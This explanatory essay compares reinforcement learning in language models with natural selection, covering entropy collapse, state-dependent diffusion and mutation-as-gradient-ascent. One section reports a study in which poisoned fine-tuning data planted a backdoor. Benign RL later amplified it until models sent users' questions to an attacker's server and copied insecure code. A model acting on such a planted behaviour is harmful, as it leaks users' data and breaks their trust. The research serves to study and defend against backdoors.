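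Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the improvement inside individual answers. They used 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, on which reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They first tried to get the same gain by sharpening the base model, which means favouring answers that are already likely. Sharpening brought no consistent gain on the AIME, and on an easier benchmark it recovered 18% to 27% of the improvement for the three models tested. Reinforcement learning had therefore done more than raise the probability of answers that were already likely.

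Next they let the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Starting every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, alone recovered 35%. Most of the substitutions they examined changed ordinary wording. Simple rules could not replace the trained model's choices. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

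With 256 attempts, this hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the base model 61.6%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was narrowly short of significance. The result shows that the trained model's choices are better than its own pass@256 suggests, because its loss of variety also lowers that score. Zhang and colleagues say the result does not establish that training created new reasoning paths.

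Based on these experiments, "only amplifies" is a fair description of much short training with all-or-nothing rewards, but a poor one of reinforcement learning in general. New abilities appear when the model already has the component skills and the rewards lead it step by step to combine them. Most of the evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is a weak guide to how far the largest training runs can extend a model's abilities.

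### When the amplified variant is harmful

Amplification alone can change a model drastically. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a rare behaviour in two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. They added poisoned examples to the supervised fine-tuning data in which the model forwards the user's question to a server controlled by an attacker. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server in 0% to 0.2% of cases. They then trained the models with ordinary reinforcement learning, using clean data and an uncompromised reward. Because the server always returned the right answer, contacting it earned more reward than working the problem out. The rate rose to 40–98% on training prompts and 13–30% on unfamiliar questions.

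In the main Qwen run, the recorded rate of contacting the server stayed at exactly zero for 144 updates and then climbed to nearly 100% by update 300. The ordinary policy gradient produces this pattern when a good action starts out rare. A few earlier calls probably went unrecorded, because the paper reports that contacting the server had a higher advantage from about update 80, which would be impossible without any calls. A low rate before training or during its first hundred updates is therefore weak evidence of safety.

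The reference penalty, which had a weight of 0.04 in the Qwen experiments, was too weak to keep the behaviour rare. At that weight, the penalty formula lets a reward gap of 0.5, roughly the difference between the model's own accuracy and the server's, increase the odds of a behaviour about 270,000-fold. GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes the exact figure, but the penalty would still have been too weak.

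A second Qwen model, trained with fewer poisoned examples, did not develop the behaviour in 600 updates. Lai and colleagues infer that the planted behaviour needs a minimum strength, but it may also have needed more time. At the ordinary gradient's pace, a behaviour ten times rarer would need well over a thousand updates. If a run ends before then, we can't tell whether the variant was spreading slowly or had gone extinct.

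The server could also attach material to its answers. In one experiment, it added examples of insecure code, which Qwen copied into its replies. The code earned no reward itself but accompanied correct answers, which makes it a clearer case of trait hitchhiking than the copied hints in the previous section. Qwen's rate of insecure code on new programming questions rose from 6% to 72%, counting only replies in which it did not contact the server. When the server instead attached an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy it, but its safety training did not stop it from sending users' questions to the server.

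## What happens when the rate of variation depends on performance?

The mutation rates and entropy bonuses in the previous section mostly had a fixed strength, regardless of how well the learner was doing. Suppose instead that a learner changes more when it does badly and less when it does well. It will tend to spend more of its time in good states, even though it copies nothing and never compares states.

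### Leaving bad states sooner

A learner that moves between two states might leave the first with probability 0.1 per time step and the second with probability 0.01. On average it would stay in the first for 10 steps at a time and in the second for 100, so it would spend 100/110, or 91%, of its time in the second. With more than two states, the time spent in each is still proportional to one over the probability of leaving it, provided the learner picks its next state at random.

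Pure selection would eventually give the better state all the probability. Here its share levels off at 91% because the learner still sometimes leaves that state. Halving both rates doesn't change the share, which depends only on their ratio.

Win-stay, lose-shift is a learning rule that works this way. The learner repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure, so the rate at which it leaves an action is that action's failure rate. The statistician Herbert Robbins analysed the rule in 1952 for a player choosing between two biased coins. Success rates of 90% and 99% give the leaving rates above. With success rates of 60% and 90%, the learner picks the better action 80% of the time and succeeds in 84% of trials. It can't get locked into the worse action, as a Cross learner can, but it never stops making avoidable mistakes. The rule is also weak when both actions usually fail.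 If they succeed 10% and 20% of the time, the leaving rates are 0.9 and 0.8, and the learner picks the better action in only 53% of trials.

### The 1/D density

For the continuous version, let the learner's state be a position $x$ on a line, such as the value of one parameter. The learner takes small random steps, equally likely to go left or right, within a range it cannot leave. Its variation rate $D(x)$ is half the mean squared step per unit of time. If the state being left determines the size of the step, the probability density $\rho$ of finding the learner at $x$ changes at the rate

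$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\left[D(x)\,\rho\right]$$

The density settles when $D(x)\rho(x)$ is the same everywhere, which means that

$$\rho(x)\propto\frac{1}{D(x)}$$

The flow of probability to the right is $-D\,\partial\rho/\partial x-D'\rho$, where $D'$ is the slope of $D$. The first term is ordinary spreading, and the second is an effective drift toward lower $D$ at a speed equal to the slope. The drift occurs because learners on the high-variation side of any point cross it more often than learners on the low-variation side cross back, even though no individual step is biased in that direction.

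This imbalance depends entirely on the assumption that the state being left sets the step size. If crossing a given boundary is equally easy in both directions, the imbalance disappears and so does the effect. Mathematicians and physicists have names for the alternatives. The last column of the table gives the share of time that a learner spends in the quieter of two regions of equal size, when $D$ is ten times lower there:

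| State that sets the step size | Convention | Long-run density | Time in the quieter region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one being left | Itô | $1/D$ | 91% |
| The midpoint of the step | Stratonovich | $1/\sqrt D$ | 76% |
| The one being entered | Isothermal | Flat | 50% |

*A Paradox of State-Dependent Diffusion and How to Resolve It* (2012) shows that the isothermal convention is equivalent to the Itô one plus a drift toward higher $D$, which cancels the accumulation. For particles in a liquid, the physics constrains the choice of convention. Particles move more slowly near a wall because of friction, but at a uniform temperature and with no force on them, they should not gather there. *State-dependent diffusion* (Lau and Lubensky, 2007) shows that a correct equation must therefore contain an extra drift term whose size depends on the convention. The Itô convention does describe some physical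 systems, such as a particle whose surroundings vary in temperature but not in friction (*Monte Carlo Approaches for Simulating a Particle at a Diffusivity Interface*, 2012). Physicists don't entirely agree about the correct equilibrium, and *Equilibrium with coordinate dependent diffusion* (2023) treats the $1/D$ density as a true equilibrium.

A learning program's code determines which convention applies. A program that receives its latest reward, sets a step size and then moves follows the Itô convention. If it also rejects some moves so that every step is as frequent as its reverse, its density is flat and it learns nothing from the variable step size.

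Even under the Itô convention, the effect is too weak to search a large space. If one state in a million is good, and the learner leaves good states 1,000 times less readily than the others, it still spends only about 0.1% of its time in them. A population that copies its successful members does much better, because a good variant can multiply in every generation until it takes over.

### Bacteria that gather where they slow down

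Swimming bacteria show the same kind of accumulation. *Dynamic density shaping of photokinetic E. coli* used a strain whose swimming speed depends on light intensity. If the cells turn in random directions and all adjust their speed to the light instantly and in the same way, a density inversely proportional to the local speed is a steady state.

That is not quite the $1/D$ law. Over long periods a swimming cell moves like a diffusing particle, and *Dynamics-dependent density distribution in active suspensions* gives its effective $D$ as roughly its speed squared times the time it keeps to one direction. If that time is constant, one over the speed is proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$, so these bacteria belong in the middle row of the table.

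*Self-generated oxygen gradients control collective aggregation of photosynthetic microbes* reports that, in another species, the cells in the centre of their compartment slowed down sharply after a change in the light, and the density there began to rise about 4 to 7 seconds later.

The density formula does not include how often the cells turn, so turning less often in good places would not by itself make bacteria gather there. *E. coli* finds food by using a memory of recent conditions. A cell turns less often when the concentration of food has risen over the past few seconds, which moves it toward higher concentrations. This resembles the use of an advantage in reinforcement learning, because the cell responds to whether conditions are better than they recently were.

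### Mutation under stress

Some bacteria mutate faster when they are starving or when their DNA is damaged. Biologists call this stress-induced mutagenesis, and they disagree about whether it evolved because it speeds up adaptation or is a side effect of emergency repair. The mutation rate depends on the cell's condition before the mutation, as in the Itô convention, so lineages would tend to accumulate in states of low stress even if they all reproduced equally.

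In the model in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, agents copy the policies of better-rewarded neighbours, and their policies also mutate at a constant rate. The paper's discussion section suggests that letting the mutation rate depend on reward might help explain stress-induced mutagenesis, but leaves the calculation to future work. If low reward means more mutation, copying and the $1/D$ effect should both favour better-rewarded policies.

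The theory does derive a different effect of noise. In one example, agents earn more the closer their remembered velocity is to a target, and agents that respond more strongly to a driving force also move more erratically. The population settles on a response slightly too weak to reach the target, because steadier agents earn more consistent rewards. This preference for less noisy states comes from the reward, so it would remain under a different convention, whereas the $1/D$ effect would not.

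### Can selection find a good mutation rate?

Selection could also adjust the mutation rate if lineages inherit it. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* using Avida, a virtual world in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions each, and programs that performed logic operations reproduced faster.

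The researchers fixed the mutation rate at 15 different values and ran each for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let the rate itself mutate and evolve. In populations that started above the best rate, the rate fell past it, and in those that started below, it stayed more than a hundred times too low. The average logarithm (base 10) of final fitness was 14.5 at the best fixed rate, but only 4.6 in populations whose rates evolved from a high starting point and 1.2 in those that started low.

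The $1/D$ effect cannot explain the fall, because in the main experiments high and low mutation rates were equally likely to change. Clune and colleagues traced the fall to short-term selection. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less has healthier offspring straight away, while the benefits of mutation come later. Programs that never mutated competed against otherwise identical programs with the best long-term mutation rate, and won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations.

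The outcome depended on the fitness landscape. In a simpler version with 10-instruction genomes, selection produced nearly the best mutation rate when the valley between fitness peaks was narrow or absent. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell. A mutant that can cross a wide valley takes a long time to appear, and lineages with lower mutation rates can take over in the meantime, which delays the crossing further.

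To check this, the researchers placed one program with the best rate on the far side of a valley at the start of each contest. Its lineage then took over in 242 of 250 contests against rivals that mutated a quarter as often, up from 149 when it had to cross the valley first. The conditions were favourable for selection, because the populations were large and there was no sexual recombination to separate a high mutation rate from the good mutations it produces. The result is a warning for engineers who let an algorithm evolve its own step size, as some evolution strategies do. Clune and colleagues conclude that a high fixed rate will often work better on complex problems.

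### Why policies become less random

A softmax policy's rate of variation depends on its confidence. Consider two actions, one with probability $p$, and rewards decided by coin tosses, so that there is nothing to learn. Under the ordinary policy gradient, each update moves the log-odds up or down with no average bias, and the mean squared change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so $D$ is about 25 times lower at 99% than at 50%. Because $D$ shrinks towards zero at both ends, the $1/D$ formula implies that the learner spends an ever larger share of its time almost certain of one action. If the learner instead divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, as a natural gradient estimated from samples does, $D$ is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, and in the long run every value of $p$ is equally common.

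Bacteria mutate more under stress, but a confident policy varies little whether it is right or wrong. Similarly, when GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, the chance that all eight get the same reward, leaving nothing to learn from, is 92% whether the model succeeds 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

In language models, the loss of randomness is called *entropy collapse*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, by which time it had largely stopped exploring. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In runs of 2,400 updates, the first 200 accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. Accuracy $R$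 and average entropy per token $H$ followed the curve

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and training set. If $a$ were 20 percentage points and $b$ were 60, accuracy would be 27% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. The last figure is a ceiling, because there is no entropy left to lose. After fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps, the researchers predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

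The law applies to training without any measure to protect entropy, and Cui and colleagues say it may not be universal. Part of the fit is also unsurprising, because when a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, its accuracy fixes its entropy, so every learning rule produces the same curve. A similar constraint may explain why changing the training algorithm left $a$ and $b$ unchanged.

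Selection theory explains why entropy falls. Entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, so the Price equation applies to it. Under the replicator equation it gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ln p,\,r)$$

because the transmission term is zero for small steps. Cui and colleagues derive the same formula for the natural policy gradient, and a version with an extra factor of $p$ for the ordinary one. Entropy falls when the more probable answers are also the better ones, and it can rise when a rare answer is better. If a good action starts at 1% against a single useless rival, entropy rises until the action reaches 50% and only then begins to fall. In the run where Cui and colleagues measured the covariance, it stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy prompts. Training was therefore mostly strengthening answers that the model already favoured.

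### Does lower entropy buy higher reward?

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. It used an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level, while accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions. A model can therefore improve without the exchange of entropy for performance that the law describes.

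In another test, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on coin-toss rewards, with and without clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a probability. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy often improved in the unclipped runs. For a policy with two options, their theory predicts that an unclipped update lowers entropy on average when the more likely option's probability is below about 82%, and raises entropy when it is higher. They conclude that a rise or fall in entropy does not determine whether performance improves. Researchers disagree about why random rewards should help at all.

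*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, November 2026) compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, which reduced the variety of its models' solutions more than their first-attempt accuracy. The GTPO models solved 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems on the first attempt, only slightly fewer than the GRPO models. With 64 attempts, they solved 86% and 90%, compared with 93% and 95% for the untrained models.

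Yu and colleagues also found that wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right ones at all 12 endpoints they checked. The difference was statistically clear at 10 of them when they compared answers to the same questions. A fall in entropy can therefore come partly from making fewer errors. It can also come from losing good alternatives, since every trained model they could assess kept only part of its original variety of correct solution methods, between 84% and 99.9%. Each training method had only one run per model size, so small differences between them mean little.

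The covariance formula held up better than the law. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of the models, and it predicted the size of the change fairly closely. Yu and colleagues used the measured changes in the models' scores, which may be why they found a much closer match than *Revisiting Entropy* did when it started from advantages.

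### Remedies for entropy collapse

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) notes that low entropy also limits the size of the policy gradient, so a policy that has lost most of its variety learns slowly from what remains. Cui and colleagues first tried an ordinary entropy bonus. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 stabilised entropy but did not outperform other methods.

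A second remedy, *clip-higher*, loosens GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can increase. GRPO usually stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% in relative terms, so a token at 1% can gain only about 0.2 percentage points from a batch, while one at 60% can gain 12. Clip-higher raises the limit to 28%, which gives rare tokens more room to grow. In *Revisiting Entropy*, this was enough to make entropy rise during training.

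Cui and colleagues aimed instead at the few tokens that do most of the damage. At the start of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their method Clip-Cov leaves a random 0.02% of tokens, chosen from those with high covariance, out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

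| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The later comparison by Yu and colleagues gives the two methods mixed support. KL-Cov had the best average at 7 billion parameters and Clip-Cov the best at 3 billion. But late in training, the larger Clip-Cov model's accuracy fell to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. Because nearly every answer failed, the model had few differences in reward to learn from, and its accuracy stayed low. A learner that varied more when it did badly would have had a chance to recover.

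All these remedies preserve variety whether or not it is useful. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object that an entropy bonus keeps some probability on every action, including very bad ones. They propose training on several possible reward functions at once and scoring a set of answers by the best answer under each function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, each rewards a different answer, and the model gives two answers per prompt. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 on average, while one that picks between the two at random each time scores 0.75. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, the best policy divides its probability equally among the answers that are right under some reward function and gives none to the rest. Unlike an entropy bonus, the method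 requires someone to supply the range of plausible reward functions.

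## When does mutation with selection behave like gradient ascent?

If mutations are small and have no preferred direction, a learner that mutates its parameters at random and keeps only the improvements will, on average, move straight up the fitness gradient. This is the closest link between natural selection and the methods that train neural networks. A policy gradient method, however, works out a direction before it moves, while in a large network almost all of any single mutation goes in directions that don't improve fitness.

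### Hill climbing with small mutations

Let $f(\theta)$ be the fitness of a parameter vector $\theta$, for example the expected reward of the policy it produces. At each step, a hill climber adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ to each parameter. It keeps the new vector if fitness has not fallen and otherwise goes back to the old one.

If $s$ is small enough, the landscape is close to an even slope over the length of one mutation. Write $g$ for the gradient and $|g|$ for its steepness. The mutation then changes fitness by

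$$\Delta f\approx s\,|g|\,z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number that measures how far the mutation goes uphill, in units of $s$. The climber accepts the mutation when $z$ is positive, which happens half the time. Counting a rejection as a step of zero, the average uphill movement per mutation is

$$s\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.4\,s$$

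(The accepted mutations alone average $0.8s$.) Movement perpendicular to the gradient doesn't affect acceptance and is equally likely to go either way, so it averages zero. The average step therefore points exactly along the gradient.

The hill climber uses only the sign of $\Delta f$, so its average step is $0.4s$ however steep the slope is. Ordinary gradient ascent, by contrast, takes a step ten times as long on a slope ten times as steep.

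Individual steps can differ greatly from the average step. In a network with 10,000 parameters, a typical mutation has a length of $100s$, and an accepted one moves only about $0.8s$ uphill, so it points about 89.5 degrees away from the gradient. Over many steps, the uphill movements add up while the sideways movements partly cancel. On an even slope with $N$ parameters, the uphill distance exceeds the net sideways distance after about $\pi N$ mutations, or 31,000 in this example.

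Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, studied a related algorithm that tries many mutations and keeps the best. They proved that as the mutations become smaller and more numerous, its step converges on average to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small random batches of training examples. The number of mutations needed is impractically large, since above 100 dimensions no realistic sample will contain a mutation within 30 degrees of the gradient. The algorithm can still learn without such a mutation. With 20 mutations per step, it trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy in 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing.

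Averaging 100 small improving mutations keeps the whole uphill part they share and shrinks the sideways part to a tenth of its size in a single mutation. Kucharavy and colleagues also found that the angles between improving mutations looked just like the angles between random ones, and concluded that averaging improving mutations is probably a mistake. This doesn't follow for small mutations, because in a network of the size they studied, the shared uphill part shifts the angle between two improving mutations by less than a hundredth of a degree, which would be very hard to detect.

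### How small the mutations have to be

On a curved landscape, sideways movement costs fitness. Suppose fitness falls off evenly in all directions from a single peak, like a dome, and the climber is at a distance $R$ from it. The sideways part of a mutation takes the climber about $Ns^2/2R$ further from the peak, and the mutation is an improvement only if its uphill part more than makes up for this. With 10,000 parameters and a distance of 1, the results are:

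| Mutation size $s$ | Share of mutations that improve fitness | Average progress per mutation, in millionths | Progress predicted by $0.4s$, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 48% | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 31% | 20 | 40 |
| 0.0005 | 0.6% | 1 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 0.00003% | 0.00005 | 400 |

The small-mutation formula works in the top row and fails completely in the bottom row. The limit on $s$ is proportional to $R/N$, so it gets tighter as the network grows and as the search nears the peak. Large mutations also turn the average step away from the gradient when the landscape curves more sharply in some directions than in others.

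A fixed mutation size is therefore wrong most of the time. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) describes a common remedy, the one-fifth success rule, which enlarges mutations when more than about one in five succeed and shrinks them otherwise. On the dome, progress is fastest when 27% of mutations succeed, but at that rate it is less than half of what the $0.4s$ formula predicts. The formula is therefore inaccurate for a hill climber tuned for speed.

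### Accepting some harmful mutations

Natural selection is less strict than a hill climber, because a slightly worse variant sometimes survives by luck. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a rule that allows for this. They work with a loss, a measure of error that training should lower, so going downhill in loss means going uphill in fitness. Their algorithm accepts every mutation that does not raise the loss. If a mutation raises the loss by $\Delta U$, it accepts the mutation with probability

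$$e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}$$

This is the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles, and $\beta$ is one over a temperature. At $\beta=1000$, a mutation that raises the loss by 0.001 has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that raises it by 0.01 has almost none.

When mutations are small enough, the algorithm accepts nearly all of them, but slightly fewer of the harmful ones. A mutation that goes a distance $sz$ in the harmful direction loses a fraction $\beta s|g|z$ of its chance of acceptance. Averaging over all mutations gives a step of

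$$-\frac{\beta s^2}{2}\nabla U$$

which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta s^2/2$. Here steepness does matter, because the chance of rejection depends on how harmful the mutation is. Each mutation also adds white noise, meaning random movement that is independent from step to step, with variance $s^2$ in every parameter.

At zero temperature (infinite $\beta$), the rule becomes hill climbing. The average step is again $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ however steep the gradient is, and the variance of the noise falls to $s^2/2$ because the algorithm rejects half the mutations. Whitelam and colleagues call this clipped gradient descent, but clipping usually shortens only the steepest gradients, while here steepness never affects the size of the average step.

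The two cases differ in how closely a single run follows the gradient. At zero temperature, mutations a tenth of the size make progress ten times slower but cut the noise variance per mutation a hundredfold, so the run accumulates a tenth of the variance over the same distance. In the limit of small mutations, it follows the gradient exactly. At any other temperature, mutations a tenth of the size slow progress a hundredfold, so the run accumulates as much noise over the same distance as before, however small the mutations become.

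In the long run, the finite-temperature algorithm visits each parameter setting in proportion to $e^{-\beta U}$, where $U$ is the loss. An entropy bonus with weight $1/\beta$ gives a policy's action probabilities the same form, with reward in place of $-U$.

### The numerical tests

Whitelam and colleagues checked the theory by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. The smallest had one hidden layer of 30 units and 90 parameters. At zero temperature, with mutations sized so that ten matched one gradient step, individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs stayed close to that path, apart from some discrepancy in the largest parameters. The comparison covered about ten million mutations and one million gradient steps.

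A network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters gave the same result, and the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. With a wider one-layer network at $\beta=1000$, single runs looked little like gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs resembled it, though less closely than at zero temperature. When the researchers made the mutations larger, the results no longer matched gradient descent. According to their analysis, moderately large mutations still allow a different kind of learning, and very large ones prevent it.

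These tests support the theory where it ought to hold, on small networks whose loss the program can calculate exactly. Gradient descent follows the slope at one point, whereas the average run moves according to the average slope over all the points the runs have reached. The two match only if the runs stay close together or the slope changes linearly. If half the runs end up in one valley and half in another, their average may be a poor network on the ridge between them. When the runs' mean loss equals that of gradient descent, any variation in loss means that some runs do better, and an algorithm that copies those runs can reach a lower loss than gradient descent.

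### Mutating a policy's parameters

If fitness is expected reward, the gradient in these results is the ordinary policy gradient, so mutation and selection among parameter vectors do not produce the replicator equation among actions. With one score per action, the average update contains an extra factor of $p_a$, so a rare best action can still fall behind a common second-best one.

With two actions that earn 1 and 0, a hill climber that compares expected rewards exactly differs from gradient ascent only in speed. It moves as fast on a plateau as on a steep slope. With mutations of size 0.01, it needs about 800 mutations to raise the better action's probability from 1% to 50%, and about 2,400 if the probability starts at one in a million. Ordinary gradient ascent takes roughly 10,000 times as long from one in a million as from 1%.

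Reinforcement learners cannot make such exact comparisons, because they estimate expected reward from samples. At one in a million, a mutation of size 0.01 changes the expected reward by about 0.00000001, and detecting that would take billions of trials. Suppose each comparison has a random error with standard deviation $\tau$, much larger than the true difference. The climber then accepts a mutation with probability of about $\tfrac12+0.4\,\Delta f/\tau$, and its average step becomes

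$$\frac{0.4\,s^2}{\tau}\,g$$

The step is again proportional to the gradient, so hill climbing is slow where the slope is gentle. Noise in the rewards has turned it into ordinary gradient ascent with additional random movement.

### When natural selection itself climbs the gradient

The same reasoning works for a very simple model of natural selection. One parent divides into an exact clone and a mutant, and one of these becomes the next parent. Let $a(\Delta f)$ be the probability that the mutant wins, and suppose that it rises smoothly with the mutant's advantage in fitness. The average step is then $a'(0)\,s^2 g$, where $a'(0)$ is the slope of this probability when the two are equally fit. The model needs six conditions:

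| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Fitness depends only on the genome | The landscape changes as other organisms or the environment change |
| The genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers | Neighbouring genomes differ in fitness, but there is no exact gradient |
| Mutations are equally likely in all directions | The average step tilts toward the directions with larger mutations |
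| Mutations are extremely small | Curvature affects which mutants survive |
| Only one mutant competes at a time | A good mutation can lose to a better one that arose in another lineage |
| Lineages do not exchange genes | Offspring can land far from either parent |

Real organisms meet none of these conditions fully, but some failures matter less than others. If mutations in one trait are typically three times as large as in another, the first trait evolves nine times as fast on an equal slope. The population still goes uphill, but not by the steepest route. A large population behaves like the simple model if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to every member or dies out before the next arrives. The simple model's probability that the mutant wins is then replaced by the probability that its mutation spreads to everyone.

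Recombination can restore the match with gradient ascent even when many mutations are present at once. If the population mixes thoroughly, without splitting into separate species, and every mutation has a tiny effect, the effects add up and selection acts on each mutation separately. The argument fails when genes interact. Two neural networks might compute the same function with two internal units swapped. A child that takes the first unit from one parent and the second from the other gets two copies of one unit and lacks the other. No gradient measured at either parent would predict this result. Kucharavy and colleagues similarly point to studies in which networks halfway between two good solutions tend to perform badly.

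Even when all six conditions hold, the claim that "natural selection equals stochastic gradient descent" is too strong, because the average direction matches but the noise does not. The match in direction is almost inevitable. Mutation treats all directions alike and the steps are too small for curvature to matter, so the gradient is the only thing in the model that could single out a direction. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the noise comes from the choice of training examples. If every example pushes two parameters up together or down together, their random movements are perfectly correlated. In the selection model, the random movements of the same two parameters are independent. Results that depend on the average direction therefore carry over from one process to the other, but results about the noise may not.

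### Variance as a learning rate

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects to the temperature in Whitelam's rule because it comes from physics and has no counterpart in population genetics. He accepts the mathematics but calls the result "scientifically inert" for biologists. The objection matters little for direction, since any smooth rule that favours fitter mutants gives the same direction, but the choice of rule does affect the size of the noise.

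His own derivation starts from a whole asexual population, in which each member reproduces in proportion to its fitness $F$ and every offspring mutates slightly. If the population is a narrow bell-shaped cloud of parameter vectors with variance $V$ in each direction, its mean moves in one generation by

$$V\,\nabla\ln F$$

and mutations of size $\mu$ then add $\mu^2$ to the variance. The variance acts as the learning rate. The descendants of a single individual start with none, so selection has nothing to work on in the first generation. With $\mu=0.01$, the learning rate reaches about 0.01 after 100 generations, and the population speeds up as it spreads.

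Near a peak, selection removes outlying members and reduces the population's variance. If the curvature of log fitness has size $h$, Grimmer's equations reach equilibrium when the variance is about $\mu/\sqrt h$. The population therefore takes smaller steps in sharply curved directions without anyone setting a learning rate. The hill climber adjusts its steps only if someone adds a mechanism such as the one-fifth rule.

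Random drift appears only when one follows part of the population. A simulation can track a single lineage by picking, in each generation, a random sub-population narrow enough to keep $V$ constant. The lineage then follows gradient ascent on log fitness plus noise of variance $\mu^2$. To recover the whole population, one has to weight each lineage by its accumulated fitness rather than take a plain average over runs. Grimmer illustrates the difference with a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness. A single lineage gets out only by random drift, but the whole population spreads through the corridors and reaches the exit at a predictable time.

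### The replicator equation as a gradient

The replicator equation also climbs a gradient, but through the space of probabilities instead of the space of parameters. "Steepest" depends on how one measures distance. In 1979 the mathematician Siavash Shahshahani introduced a measure suited to populations, in which a small change $dp$ in the shares of the variants has the squared length

$$\sum_a\frac{(dp_a)^2}{p_a}$$

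Raising a share from 1% to 2% contributes 50 times as much to this sum as raising another from 50% to 51%. Among changes of a given length that keep the shares adding up to one, the change that raises average reward $J$ the most has $dp_a$ proportional to $p_a(r_a-J)$, which is the replicator equation. With ordinary distance, the steepest change would lack the factor $p_a$ and could push a rare variant's share below zero.

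*Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) shows that Shahshahani's measure is identical to the Fisher information metric, which statisticians use to measure how easily data can distinguish two nearby distributions. For small changes, half the squared length of the change approximately equals the KL divergence. The natural policy gradient uses the same measure, which is why it matches the replicator equation. Shun-ichi Amari developed natural gradients for machine learning, and Frank remarks that such geometric insights stayed within their separate fields.

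Adding mutation changes the geometry, because mutation moves probability from one variant to another. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) cites a proof that a system much like the replicator equation with mutation is also a gradient flow, but under a distance that combines the Fisher metric with a measure of how much probability moves and how far.

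When fitness depends on what others do, there may be no function whose gradient selection follows. Harper states that such a function $V$ of the population's shares must have a slope with respect to each share equal to that variant's fitness. If rewards are fixed, $V$ is the average reward. If two individuals who meet always receive the same payoff as each other, $V$ is half the mean fitness. In both cases, $V$ rises as Fisher's theorem predicts.

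Rock-paper-scissors has no such function, because pure selection cycles in that game and a quantity that always rises cannot return to an earlier value. Selection can still converge in some games without such a function. Harper proves that if a mixture of strategies earns more against any nearby population than that population earns against itself, the KL divergence from the population to the mixture keeps falling once the population is close enough.

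## Why do both processes get stuck on rugged landscapes?

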